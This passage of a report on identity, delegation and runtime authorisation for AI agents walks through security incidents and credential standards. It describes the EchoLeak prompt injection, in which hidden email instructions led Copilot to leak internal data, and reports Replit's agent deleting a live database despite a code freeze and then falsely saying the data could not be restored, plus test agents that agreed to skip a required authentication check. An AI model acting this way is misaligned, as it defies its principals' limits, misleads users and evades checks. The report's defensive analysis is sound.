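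Dantuluri and Sundi simulated the same effect in 2,000 random cases of one agent handing work to another. A compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 actions in the simulated environment when agents passed on the same credential, but an average of only 1.5 when every handover narrowed the credential to the subtask. The 8,100 figure is just the size of the environment they chose, and their employer, VotalAI, sells a product based on similar principles. Still, it makes sense that a narrowed credential limits the damage no matter how large the company's systems are.

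They also found nothing in the default settings of LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three popular toolkits for building agents, that narrows authority between agents. Developers have to add those limits themselves. They can't safely let the model that assigns the work decide how much access to give, since *From Procedures to Permissions* cites a test in which such models tended to give sub-agents too much. Copied credentials are an implementation failure because they clearly violate least privilege.

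A narrowed credential can remain valid after the circumstances that justified it have changed. In *Agent-ZTA*, Khan and Syed (2026) describe agent A delegating to B, and B to C. If an attacker compromises A after the handover, B and C still have valid credentials, and a check on C alone will pass. Khan and Syed deliberately don't call that check "intrinsically insecure", since it has no information about A's compromise. If somebody detects the compromise, a company could add that information to its existing policy engine, so this too is a matter of implementation.

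Agents also pass statements to one another, and these are harder to control. Suppose each of the manufacturer's three agents has only the permissions it needs. The checking agent reads the grey type and reports that €9,400 matches the agreed price. The payment agent, which is allowed to approve only this invoice, approves it. No agent has exceeded its authority, and every agent's identity is correct.

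The payment agent can verify that the report came from the checking agent, but the report may still be false. This is the same problem of valid identity and wrong purpose, and narrower credentials won't solve it. The manufacturer could instead have the payment system look up the price directly in the contract store.

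## What do measurements and incidents show about over-privileged agents?

In the procurement example, which uses made-up numbers, an ordinary invoice needs 3 of the agent's 14,440 permissions over individual mailboxes, contracts and supplier records. Measurements from real companies also suggest that software often has much more access than it needs. Few cover agents separately, and none reliably estimates the harm the extra access does. Incidents are better evidence of harm because investigators can often trace what an identity could reach and what somebody did with that access.

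### How much access software has

Companies have many more machine identities than employees, but the estimates of the ratio collected in *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) vary widely. Research and Markets, a market research firm, conservatively puts it above 17 to 1. The analyst firm ESG puts the average at 20 to 1, and Entro Labs, which sells security for machine identities, puts it at 144 to 1. Part of the spread probably comes from what each firm counts, since one service account can have several keys and dozens of tokens.

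Entro's figures are hard to reconcile. Its ratio of machine to human identities rose from 92:1 to 144:1 in a year, an increase of 57%, while the number of machine identities rose by 44%. Both can be true only if the number of human identities fell by about 8% or if the two ratios cover different sets of companies.

The ratio is also a poor measure of over-privilege. The manufacturer's procurement agent shares one service account with two reporting programs. Giving each of the three its own account with narrow permissions would make the company safer, but its ratio would get worse.

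Veza, which sells software for managing access, has more direct evidence because it examined permissions instead of asking people about them. Kurtz and Krawiecka report that its data cover more than 230 billion permissions. The share that Veza considers safe and compliant fell from 70% in 2024 to 55% in 2025, and the share it calls ungoverned rose from 5% to 28%. About 1 in 20 machine identities on AWS had full administrator rights. That number is the most worrying, because full administrator rights put almost no limit on the damage an identity can do.

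These figures come from Veza's own dataset and use its own categories. Companies may buy Veza's product because their permissions are already a mess. The share of permissions that Veza classed as neither safe nor ungoverned fell from 25% to 17%, so about a third of the rise in ungoverned permissions came from a group that it hadn't considered safe.

"Ungoverned" also doesn't mean "unused". The usual way to measure unused access is to compare the permissions an identity holds with those it used over some period:

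unused share = 1 − permissions used in the period ÷ permissions held

The choice of period matters a great deal. The table assumes that every invoice the procurement agent handles involves a different contract and that the agent deals with as many suppliers as possible:

| Period | Invoices | Most permissions the agent could use | Unused share (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One invoice | 1 | 3 | 99.98% |
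| One month | 400 | 801 | 94% |
| One year | 4,800 | 6,001 | 58% |

An auditor who checked a year of logs and removed every unused permission could still leave the agent with 6,001 permissions. An attacker who took over the agent while it was processing a single invoice could use all of them. Removing unused permissions is a good first step, but the share of permissions that go unused understates how over-privileged an agent is for any one task.

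Figures for agents themselves are worse. Vakulov (2026), in *Governing Non-Human Identities in Agentic Systems*, cites only "reports" for the claims that 90% of agents have broader permissions than they require and can hold up to ten times the privileges they need. "Ten times" means very little unless we know what was counted. The procurement agent holds 1.3 times the permissions it needs if we count the nine entries on its list, and about 4,800 times if we count individual records.

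In a Vanson Bourne survey of 2,600 cybersecurity decision-makers in 20 countries, commissioned by the identity security vendor CyberArk, 68% reported that their organisations lacked identity security controls for AI. Kurtz and Krawiecka also cite *State of AI Agent Security 2026*, a survey of more than 900 executives and technical staff, in which 45.6% still relied on shared API keys for connections between agents and 88% had confirmed or suspected a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Because the 88% includes suspected incidents, it can't be used as an incident rate.

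None of this shows that over-privilege causes incidents. A company with many agents will probably have more shared keys and more incidents, even if the keys cause none of them. ESG's research comes a little closer, since two-thirds of the organisations it covered had suffered a successful attack through a compromised machine identity. But it doesn't show whether the attackers would have done less damage if those identities had fewer permissions.

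### Stolen tokens at Drift and Context.ai

An August 2025 theft involving the AI chat agent Drift was close to a natural experiment. Companies use Drift to talk to visitors on their websites and connect it to their own systems, most often Salesforce, a SaaS product for managing customer records. Salesloft, the company behind Drift, held the OAuth tokens for these connections.

Attackers got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, then reached Drift's AWS environment and took tokens for customers' Salesforce systems, according to the company's statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. From 8 to 18 August, they used the tokens to export large amounts of data from those systems. They searched the stolen data for credentials such as passwords and AWS keys, which led Google's investigators to conclude that they mainly wanted more credentials (Larsen, Lin and colleagues,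 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). The investigators found no flaw in the core Salesforce platform, which had received valid tokens and allowed what they permitted.

One of the victims was Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that used Drift to let website visitors contact it. The Drift connection could read the text of Cloudflare's support cases. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the attackers first logged in on 12 August and exported the case text on 17 August in just over three minutes. Nobody notified Cloudflare until 23 August. The company found 104 of its API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all. It found no sign that they had been misused. A chatbot that takes messages from visitors presumably needs to create support cases and perhaps read a few, but it is hard to see why it would need to export them all.

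Okta, an identity company, also used Drift, and the attackers tried its token. Okta explains in *The Salesloft incident* (2025) that the attempts failed because it had configured Salesforce to accept connections only from approved network addresses. The attack succeeded against Zscaler, a security company that had stopped using Drift in July for unrelated reasons but left its token active, planning to retire it by the end of August. According to CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*, the first alert reached Zscaler a week after the thefts had ended.

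This is an uncontrolled comparison of two companies, and Okta sells identity products. But the same attackers targeted both companies in the same period, and Okta's logs record the refused attempts, so the reason for the different outcomes is unusually clear. The comparison is much better evidence of cause than the surveys. Okta adds in *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) that the same controls protected it when attackers stole tokens from another supplier, Gainsight, that October.

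Okta's address restriction is consistent with zero trust, which grants no access based on network location. Okta used location only to refuse requests, and a request from an approved address still needed a valid token. The standard by Rose and colleagues allows such policies, so the Drift incident is mostly a case of companies not applying zero trust to their machine identities.

The IP address restriction might not have stopped more determined attackers. These attackers had already been inside Drift's AWS environment, so with more effort they might have sent their requests from Drift's own addresses. Okta's chief security officer, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop that they were "not persistent" and that he suspected they had used a single script to try all the tokens at once. Such restrictions can also take days or weeks to configure and test, and many SaaS vendors don't offer them.

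Short-lived tokens would have given only limited protection. Applications often hold both an access token, which may expire within hours, and a refresh token, which they use to get new access tokens. An attacker with the refresh token can therefore replace an access token that expires. Salesloft and Salesforce had to revoke both kinds.

Cloudflare now changes the secrets for its connected services every week. The attackers took about four and a half days from their first login to the final export, so a weekly change on a random day would have had roughly a 65% chance of interrupting them. But the export took only three minutes, and they could have run it on the first night.

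The usual approval process didn't catch the problem either. Drift was an approved product. Sam Curry, Zscaler's security chief, told CyberScoop that Salesloft had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire and probably hundreds of others. CyberScoop also reported that Salesloft had not explained why it kept the tokens in its cloud environment.

Shadow IT rules apply much more directly to the breach at Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for developers. Vercel itself was not a Context.ai customer, but an employee used a work account to sign up for the company's AI Office Suite, a consumer product whose agents could act in a user's other applications. The employee accepted "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026).

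Attackers broke into Context.ai's AWS environment and probably took some users' OAuth tokens. Vercel (2026) reports that they took over a Vercel employee's Google Workspace account, then the employee's Vercel account, and then reached an internal environment. They could read any environment variables that customers hadn't marked as sensitive. These settings often include passwords and keys, and a limited group of customers lost secrets this way. Vercel closed the incident in October, six months after announcing it.

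The two companies describe the same attack path but emphasise different failures. Vercel begins with the compromise of Context.ai, while Context.ai points out that Vercel's Google settings appear to have permitted the grant. Both points are fair. If Vercel had required an administrator to approve new applications, the employee could not have granted this access alone. Training might also have helped, since "Allow All" on a consent screen is a clear warning.

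Context.ai noticed the intrusion in March, told one customer it had identified as affected and shut down the product. In April it learned that the attackers had probably taken tokens too. Shutting down an application's servers doesn't cancel tokens already copied from them. Zscaler had a similar problem because it stopped using Drift before revoking Drift's access. A company that retires an agent should revoke its tokens the same day.

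### When the agent does the damage

In the Drift and Vercel cases, the attackers used the tokens directly, so the attacks didn't depend on a language model doing anything wrong. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security discovered in January 2025, did depend on the model's behavior. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could read the email, follow the instructions and leak internal information, even if the employee never clicked on anything.

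In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) report that Copilot could reach the employee's emails and every file the employee could open. Copilot worked under the employee's own identity, so the usual checks on who may read a file would have passed, even though the attacker had no account at the company. This is an example of the confused deputy problem in a product that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted by mid-2024.

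In EchoLeak, Copilot could not send email by itself. The application leaked the data when it displayed Copilot's answer, through a Microsoft service that the safeguards allowed. NIST's concept paper on agent identity leaves out systems that only fetch documents and answer questions, on the reasonable view that they can't take dangerous actions. EchoLeak suggests that such a system can still leak whatever it reads if another part of the product connects to outside systems.

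The remedies from the Drift incident would not have prevented this one. The request came from a real employee at an expected address, and even a token that expired after five minutes would have been valid for the few seconds needed. Narrower access would have reduced the possible damage, but people use Copilot because it can search everything they have. A rule that kept text from outside senders out of answers that draw on confidential files would have worked better, but only Microsoft could build it into Copilot.

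Microsoft took five months to fix the EchoLeak flaw completely, which Adir Gruss, a cofounder of Aim Security, called very long for such a problem (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Microsoft says it fixed the flaw before any customers were affected, and Reddy and Gujral mention no evidence that criminals exploited it. They call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, but it was "real-world" only in that it worked on a product in use.

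In July 2025, Replit's AI agent, which builds applications from users' instructions, deleted a live database with no attacker involved. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software executives, was using the agent to build an application and had already declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change. The database held data on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Dhaka Stream.

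The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself (Fortune, 2025). The false answer could have done more harm than the deletion if Lemkin had believed it. In the gym-booking case that the Australian Signals Directorate discusses, the agent really couldn't undo its change to another customer's place on the waiting list.

SaaStr explains that the agent had this access because Replit applications used one database for both testing and live customer data. Developers have kept the two apart for decades because human testers also delete data by mistake. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible" and announced separate databases, better recovery and a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything. Replit's *Development and production* now describes a setup in which the agent's sessions connect only to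 the development database.

The code freeze was a written instruction that the agent had the technical ability to ignore. A person might lose their job for ignoring a freeze, but an agent has no obvious equivalent reason to comply. Withholding permission to delete prevents deletion by both people and agents.

### Would older remedies have been enough?

Imagining a conventional program with the same access as the agent is one way to separate failures specific to agents from ordinary neglect. If the incident could have happened just as easily with that program, the language model wasn't the cause.

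| Incident | Identity used | Access | Damage | What should have applied | Possible with a conventional program? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, 2025 | OAuth tokens that Salesloft held for its customers | Customer records and support cases, among other data | Data theft in a campaign that targeted more than 700 companies | Zero trust: address restrictions, least privilege | Yes |
| Vercel, 2026 | OAuth token of one employee, then that employee's accounts | "Allow All" in Google Workspace, then internal systems | Secrets of a limited group of customers | Shadow IT rules: administrator approval of new applications | Yes |
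| EchoLeak, 2025 | The employee's own Copilot session | Everything the employee could read | None known | Zero trust checks applied but couldn't detect the wrong purpose | No |
| Replit, 2025 | The agent's own session | Live database, including deletion | Records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, later recovered | Zero trust: least privilege, with separate test and live databases | Only through a programming error or a person's command |

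The table offers considerable support for the view that these incidents show little that is new. Arcade, which sells software for connecting agents to other services, blames the Vercel breach on the decades-old practice of storing long-lived, broad tokens for many users in one place, and argues that prompt injection and language model bugs played no part. That explanation seems right, and it applies equally well to Drift. Separate databases would have prevented the loss at Replit without any progress in AI safety.

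Some accounts also use the word "agent" for nearly any automation. A faulty software update caused the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which had estimated losses of $5.4 billion to $10 billion, but Kurtz and Krawiecka attribute it to an "ungoverned automated agent". No model chose to install the update, so the outage is relevant to staged releases but provides almost no evidence about AI agents.

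Gruss takes the opposite view of EchoLeak. He told Goldman that agents process trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process", which he considers a basic design flaw. His company sells protection against such flaws, but the incident supports him, since valid identities and expected addresses did not stop the attack. EchoLeak is the only one of the four incidents with no known victim, so the clearest evidence here for a new kind of failure comes from a demonstration. The lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring, because the attack concealed its source from the employee, and victims of a similar attack might never have noticed.

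Even when the remedy for excessive access is an old one, agents can make people more likely to neglect it. A calendar application has little reason to request every permission in someone's account. But an agent that promises to build presentations from mail, files and chats becomes more useful with more access, so the vendor and the employee both have a reason to prefer "Allow All". The incidents are consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it, because nobody has compared how much access people grant to agents and to ordinary applications that do similar jobs.

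The old remedies are still the obvious place for the manufacturer to start. The procurement agent always runs on the same cloud account, so the manufacturer's engineers could restrict its service account to a few IP addresses wherever the SaaS vendors support this. They could also remove the account's right to change supplier records. A thief who copied the key could then not use it from elsewhere, and nobody could use the agent to redirect payments by changing bank details. Neither change would stop the supplier who hides a request for €9,400 in an invoice.

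### Which incidents become public

These four incidents are evidence about different claims, so their proportions can't be used to estimate how often agents fail or why. The wider public record is also a selected sample. The Drift attackers targeted more than 700 companies, and CyberScoop counted nearly 40 (less than 6%) that had publicly disclosed their involvement. More than 20 of those were cybersecurity vendors, which probably keep better logs than other companies and face more pressure from customers to explain themselves.

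Other cases became public for reasons that had little to do with how common they were. Aim Security found EchoLeak after spending about three months analyzing Copilot. The Replit deletion became news because the affected customer already had a large audience of software executives. If an agent wrongly deletes a few rows for a small company, or approves an invoice at twice the agreed price, the error will probably go unreported. Companies also don't publish the attacks that a narrow permission prevented unless they sell the control that worked, as Okta does.

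## What does it mean to treat an agent as a principal of its own?

The procurement agent shares a service account with two reporting programs, so if the manufacturer restricts the account to a few network addresses, the restriction also applies to those programs. If the manufacturer disables the account after a fraud, the reports stop too. A separate account for the agent would solve both problems. Most proposals for agent identity go further and would make the agent a principal with a named owner, a start and end date, and authority that a particular person has given it for a particular task.

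In law, "principal" means nearly the opposite of what it means in computer security. If Anna Weber authorised somebody to pay an invoice for her, a lawyer would call Weber the principal and the other person her agent. An AI agent can be a principal in computer security without being legally responsible for anything.

### Three ways to present an agent

Suppose Weber wants the procurement agent to pay invoice 1047. The agent could impersonate her, which means acting under her name. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, gives impersonation a strict definition, under which the agent has all of Weber's rights within some defined context and the payment system can't distinguish it from her. The company can still limit impersonation, for example to a few minutes or a single use.

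The agent could instead be an ordinary workload, meaning a running program that has an account. Its request to the payment system then identifies that account but includes no information about Weber.

With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and also proves that Weber authorised it.

| Model | Identity the payment system receives | Who answers for a wrong payment | What revocation cuts off |
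|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Anna Weber | Weber, according to the log, even if she asked for nothing | Weber's own access too, if the agent uses her login |
| Ordinary workload | The service account | The account's owner, if anyone recorded one | Every program on the account, here the agent and two reporting programs |
| Delegation | Weber and procurement-agent-01 | Weber for what she delegated, and the agent's owner for how it works | One task, or the agent everywhere, without affecting Weber |

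The workload model looks bad here mainly because three programs share an account. If an agent that works for the whole company has its own account, it may not need delegation from any one person. South (2025) wrote *Identity Management for Agentic AI* for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a common login standard. South thinks companies will most likely start with an "enhanced service account" that also records things like the agent's model and version, and notes that an agent may also switch between working independently and working for a user.

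The procurement agent is a difficult case because a supplier's email can start it at 02:13, when Weber is asleep. The supplier has no authority to order a payment, so someone inside the company has to delegate that authority before the email arrives. Weber could delegate authority over the night's invoices before she goes home. A permanent delegation from the head of purchasing would be more convenient, but would restore much of the standing privilege the company wanted to remove.

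### What the agent needs besides a name

The agent first has to prove which program it is. An API key is weak proof of that. SPIFFE, the standard for naming and certifying programs, works with software called SPIRE to replace the key with a short-lived certificate:

1. The engineers register a name for the agent and the conditions a program must meet to receive it, such as running a certain version of the software on certain servers.
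2. When the agent starts, SPIRE checks those conditions with the machine and the cloud platform. The agent doesn't need a stored password.
3. SPIRE gives the agent a certificate that contains its name and expires soon, often within an hour.
4. The agent and the service it calls check each other's certificates.
5. SPIRE replaces the certificate before it expires.

This works well on infrastructure the company controls. Another organisation usually can't see the servers where SPIRE made its checks, so South considers SPIFFE hard to extend beyond one organisation. A gateway can help by checking the agent's certificate and then calling an older service with an ordinary API key, but the service's log will probably record only the key. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, also classes SPIFFE as an identity layer with no authorisation, meaning that it doesn't decide what the agent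 may do.

The company also needs a record of why the agent exists. Kurtz and Krawiecka propose a registry that lists each agent's owner, business purpose, start date, access, connected systems and next review. Before the agent starts, they want the company to complete its entry, conduct a security review and state the minimum access the agent needs. A reviewer with that statement might well have noticed that the procurement agent doesn't need to edit contracts or change bank details.

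The named owner matters most when something changes, such as when the engineer who deployed an agent leaves the organisation, a case Valenzuela raises in *The Agent Identity Problem*. If nobody takes over the agent, it can keep working for years with permissions that nobody feels entitled to remove.

South points out that when an agent is retired, its registration and trust relationships can remain after its current credentials are revoked, which leaves a way back in. South recommends deleting the identity through SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across many applications, and then notifying every connected service. When Zscaler stopped using Drift, a process like this might have prompted it to cancel Drift's token. But the SCIM extension for agents is experimental, and the deletion works only if each service acts on it.

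The remaining part is the delegation. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose three linked tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token refers to both and carries the user's signature. A service can then check that this person gave this agent this authority. For the procurement agent, the delegation might contain the following:

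| Part | Weber's delegation |
|---|---|
| Person | Anna Weber |
| Task | Pay the 20 invoices due on 12 November |
| Tools | All six, with read-only access to contracts and supplier records |
| Budget | €60,000 in total |
| Expiry | 08:00 on 12 November |

South and colleagues expect to rely mainly on limits on resources, because ordinary software can reliably enforce a rule like "read-only access to supplier records". An instruction like "Pay the invoices due" is easier for Weber to write but much harder to enforce. They suggest that a language model translate such instructions into precise rules, which the user then reviews. An attacker may try to influence the translation, and the user may miss a mistake in it.

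Some requests will fall outside the delegation. South suggests that the agent ask a person to approve these on a phone or another device while it continues with other work. *AI Identity* objects that one standard for such requests, CIBA, cannot keep up with autonomous agents. Both seem right, since they assume different volumes of requests. If Weber had to approve every call, she would get 2,800 requests a month and would soon stop reading them, but she could easily handle a few requests a month to change a supplier's bank details.

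### Exchanging a delegation for a token

Weber's delegation covers a whole night's work, so the agent shouldn't hand all of it to every service it calls. With token exchange, the agent can trade it for a credential that covers one payment. At 02:14 the agent sends a request to the company's authorisation server, which issues tokens. These are the main fields:

| Field | Content for this payment | Required by the standard? |
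|---|---|---|
| subject_token | Proof of Weber's identity and delegation | Yes |
| actor_token | The agent's own credential | No |
| audience | The payment system | No |
| scope | Approve a payment | No |

The server checks the tokens and the company's policy. Weber's token may include a field called "may_act", which lists who is allowed to act for her. If everything is in order, the server could issue a token like this:

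```json
{
  "iss": "manufacturer-login",
  "aud": "payment-system",
  "sub": "anna.weber",
  "act": { "sub": "procurement-agent-01" },
  "scope": "payment.approve",
  "invoice": "1047",
  "max_amount_eur": 4180,
  "exp": "2026-11-12 02:19"
}
```

Here "iss" is the server that issued the token, and "aud" is the service that should accept it. The first "sub" is the person whose authority the agent is using, and "act", the actor claim, identifies the agent. A real token would give the expiry time as a number of seconds and carry a signature so that the agent couldn't change the amount.

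The payment system can now record both Weber and the agent. However, the standard doesn't define the "invoice" and "max_amount_eur" fields. The manufacturer would have to add them, and the payment system would have to enforce them. If a SaaS vendor's product ignored them, this token could permit any payment the product would normally allow. The €4,180 must also come from a source the supplier can't alter. If the server accepted the amount the agent requested, it would issue a valid token for the fraudulent €9,400.

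Support for token exchange doesn't guarantee that an agent will appear in the log. The actor token is optional, and without one the result is impersonation. Even when the agent supplies one, RFC 8693 lets the server decide whether the new token identifies both parties. A company choosing a product should therefore ask to see an actual token rather than rely on a claim of compliance with the standard.

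Revocation is another weak point because the standard creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If Weber withdraws her delegation at 02:15, the payment token stays valid until 02:19 unless the company has built an extra way to revoke it. An agent calling every two seconds could make 120 calls in those four minutes. South suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows, and a limit of one would be enough for this token.

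### Authority that can only shrink

An agent may pass part of its task to another agent. Attenuation is the rule that each handover can keep or reduce authority but never increase it:

authority passed on = authority held ∩ authority requested

The symbol ∩ means "whatever is in both". For a spending limit, the recipient gets the lower of the two amounts, and for an expiry time it gets the earlier one. Suppose the procurement agent uses a payment agent, which in turn uses a receipt agent to confirm the payment to the supplier:

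| Handover | Permitted actions | Invoices | Spending limit | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weber to procurement agent | Read contracts, read invoices and payments, approve payments, send email | All 20 due that day | €60,000 in total | 08:00 |
| 2. Procurement agent to payment agent | Read invoices and payments, approve payments, send email | Invoice 1047 | €4,180 | 02:19 |
| 3. Payment agent to receipt agent | Read payments, send email | Invoice 1047 | €0 | 02:16 |

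If someone tricks the receipt agent into requesting a payment, the payment system will reject the request because approval is no longer among the agent's permitted actions. No agent in the chain can change bank details, since Weber never delegated that permission. Dantuluri and Sundi's simulation suggests such limits can help a great deal.

Attenuation limits the permissions an agent can pass on, but the limit may still be too high. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that a model may choose the scope in the first place. The procurement agent would still comply with the rule if it gave the receipt agent all of its own permissions.

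Budgets cause a less obvious problem. Suppose the procurement agent creates five payment agents and gives each the full €60,000. Every credential passes the test, because none exceeds the limit above it, but together the agents could spend €300,000. Preventing this requires a running total. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes reserving each amount against both a per-transaction limit and a total limit before the system issues a single-use credential, so that two agents can't spend the same money at the same time.

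A company can narrow credentials in two ways. With token exchange, each agent asks a central server for a smaller token, so the company can apply its policy every time. This adds some delay to each handover. Other formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let an agent narrow a credential without contacting anyone. Macaroons do this with a chain of signatures:

new signature = HMAC(old signature, new restriction)

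HMAC is a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. The payment agent adds the restriction "read only" and passes on only the new signature. The receipt agent can add more restrictions, but it can't remove "read only" because it can't recover the old signature. The service that issued the credential knows the original secret, so it can repeat the calculation to check the signature.

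Credentials that agents narrow on their own are harder to revoke, since the central server may have no record of them. South calls revocation largely unsolved for chains of these credentials. Revocation is also more complicated when an agent works for several people, because withdrawing one person's delegation shouldn't end everyone else's. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called VERA that handles this by removing individual links between agents. A shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of authority still leads to it.

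The payment system may also need to know which agents handled a request earlier. Token exchange can record this by placing one actor claim inside another, with the current agent on the outside. But the standard by Jones and colleagues classes the earlier agents as "informational only" and forbids services from using them in access decisions. Even if the company knew its intake agent was compromised, the payment system would violate the standard if it refused a request because that agent appeared in the request's history. The authorisation server could still refuse to issue new tokens.

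Engineers have submitted drafts on this to the IETF, the body that publishes internet standards. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six formats for recording the chain of actors in a token. The chain is either declared or cryptographically verified, and the token can disclose all of it, part of it or only the current actor. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses a simpler problem, which is that different kinds of token describe actors inconsistently. It separates the registered application, the person who gave the authority and the actor using it, and labels each one by the kind of entity it is.

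### What has anyone tested?

Agents that deal with other companies could instead use decentralised identifiers (DIDs). An agent with a DID holds a private key, which lets it prove that the identifier is its own without a central login provider. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching signed credentials to the DID that describe the agent's model, tools and intended behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, a short-lived agent receives a credential that lets it use one tool on one job for 15 minutes.

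| Proposal | Main addition | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, January 2025 | A signed link between a person, an agent and a limited task | Design and legal analysis, with tests of the translation into rules left to future work |
| Huang and colleagues, May 2025 | Portable identities with signed claims about the agent | Demonstration code, with performance tests left to future work |
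| South, October 2025 | An account of which existing standards work and where they fall short | Analysis and example scenarios |
| Kurtz and Krawiecka, April 2026 | A registry, a named owner and a managed life cycle | A roadmap that no long-term study has tested |
| IETF drafts, April and June 2026 | Consistent actor fields and verifiable chains | Drafts that the IETF has not adopted as standards |

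None of these proposals comes with evidence that companies using it have fewer incidents. Their components are better established. Token exchange is a published standard, companies already run SPIFFE for ordinary programs, and South considers existing methods adequate for an agent that uses several tools inside one organisation while its user is present. The open problems mostly concern work across organisations, long unattended tasks and chains of agents. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes common fields for these chains, which could also help vendors' current identity products for agents work together.

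Work on decentralized identifiers (DIDs) has produced some prototypes. In *AgentDID*, Xu and Liu (2026) report that their system can authenticate agents at scale and check whether their context and capabilities are still valid. The prototype in *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) is much further from production. It ran on a single workstation, kept its ledger in memory and used a placeholder for one of the cryptographic checks.

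*AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025) describes agents that are supposed to authenticate each other before they talk. Kurtz and Krawiecka report that in one test run of such a system, the two agents agreed to skip the check in one direction, although their policy required it. The designers of the test thought the language model had treated the policy as negotiable. Ordinary software outside the model should therefore do the check, and the agents should not be able to waive it.

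For the manufacturer, decentralised identifiers would be a lot of work for little benefit. Huang and colleagues themselves rate the decentralised approach "Low" for use inside a company and the centralised one "High". Decentralised identifiers might be worth the work for an agent that negotiates with hundreds of suppliers' agents.

### Is a separate identity worth the trouble?

A separate identity shows who acted but not why, so it wouldn't expose the supplier's hidden request for €9,400. Hardware checks don't solve this either. Kurtz and Krawiecka explain that these checks can prove which code is running, but a language model running the same code can behave in many different ways.

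This is a serious limit, but it is mainly an argument against relying on identity alone. A delegation that permits one €4,180 payment reduces the loss from a hijacked agent, whatever caused it to misbehave. The identity mostly helps afterwards, when the company wants to find out what else the agent did and shut it down.

It is also unclear what counts as one agent, because software can be copied in seconds. Booth and colleagues leave open whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task. Huang and colleagues would give every copy, sub-agent and short-lived run its own identifier, linked to its parent, and would record a cryptographic fingerprint of the model. The manufacturer probably couldn't record that fingerprint if it rents a model over the internet, because it never has the model's files.

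A simpler arrangement would give the procurement agent one registry entry and each run its own session number. The entry would list the agent's owner and permissions, and investigators could use the session number to identify a particular run. If the provider replaces the model, the entry stays the same, but the owner should review it because the agent may behave differently.

The choice affects the amount of administration. If the manufacturer split the work among three agents and registered each run separately, 4,800 invoices a year would create 14,400 entries, compared with three if it registered each agent once. Software can issue and expire credentials automatically, so the number of certificates isn't a big concern, but reviews by people are harder to automate. A company that reviews each of its 300 agents for half an hour twice a year spends 300 hours a year on reviews. That much review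 is reasonable for agents that move money, but probably excessive for one that books meeting rooms.

Treating an agent as a separate principal could also let people shift blame onto it. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot on its website. South and colleagues report that the judge rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's own systems. They think signed delegations would make responsibility clearer, since a third party could see who had authorised the agent and for what.

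That seems right for disputes between companies. Inside a company, naming an owner can achieve almost nothing if that person has no control over the agent. If Weber clicks "delegate" every evening because her manager expects it, she becomes responsible for payments she never sees and an agent she can't change. The named owner should be someone who can narrow the agent's permissions or switch it off, such as the head of purchasing.

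With Hardy's capabilities, the token itself is the permission, so a company might not need a new class of identity for agents. The payment system could accept a token for one approval of invoice 1047, up to €4,180, without checking whether the holder was a person, a script or an AI agent. This is simpler, and the damage from a stolen token would be small. But if holding the token is the only proof required, the log won't show who used it. The company could tie each token to a key that only the intended holder has, but it would then have to track who holds which key, which is much of what an identity system does.

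*Provable Authority* takes a middle position, treating agents as one of four classes of subject and checking them against the same record of authority as human employees. Many companies already have a list of who may sign for how much, so the manufacturer could add a line that lets the procurement agent approve up to €5,000. The manufacturer would still need a separate account and a named owner for the agent, but it wouldn't need separate spending rules for software.

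## How do runtime controls decide on each action, and how well do they work?

Runtime authorisation means deciding on each of an agent's actions just before it happens, using the task and the context as well as the agent's identity. A €5,000 limit on the procurement agent's approvals would stop the supplier who hides a request for €9,400 in an invoice, but the supplier could ask for €4,900 instead. If the contract price is €4,180, the manufacturer still loses €720, and the payment passes every check on identity, permissions and spending. To catch the overcharge, the manufacturer has to compare the payment with the contract before the money goes out.

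### One decision, step by step

The designs differ a lot in detail, but most follow roughly the same procedure:

1. The model proposes a tool call, and a gate outside the model holds it. The gate fixes the exact inputs so that nobody can change the amount after the check.
2. The gate collects what the company knows about the call: who is asking and for whom, what the task is, where each input came from, and what the agent has already done.
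3. It tests the call against the company's policy.
4. It allows the call, narrows it, asks a person or refuses.
5. It records the request, the facts it used, the decision and the result. The record becomes part of the history for the next call.

The gate has to be outside the agent's own program. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, by two employees of the vendor Aurite AI, calls checks inside that program the weakest kind, because the same fault can break both the agent and the check, and the same team edits both. The paper's gate also consults a kill switch at every decision, so an administrator can stop an agent at its next action without waiting for a credential to expire. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a decision can carry duties, such as "allow, but get a manager's approval first".

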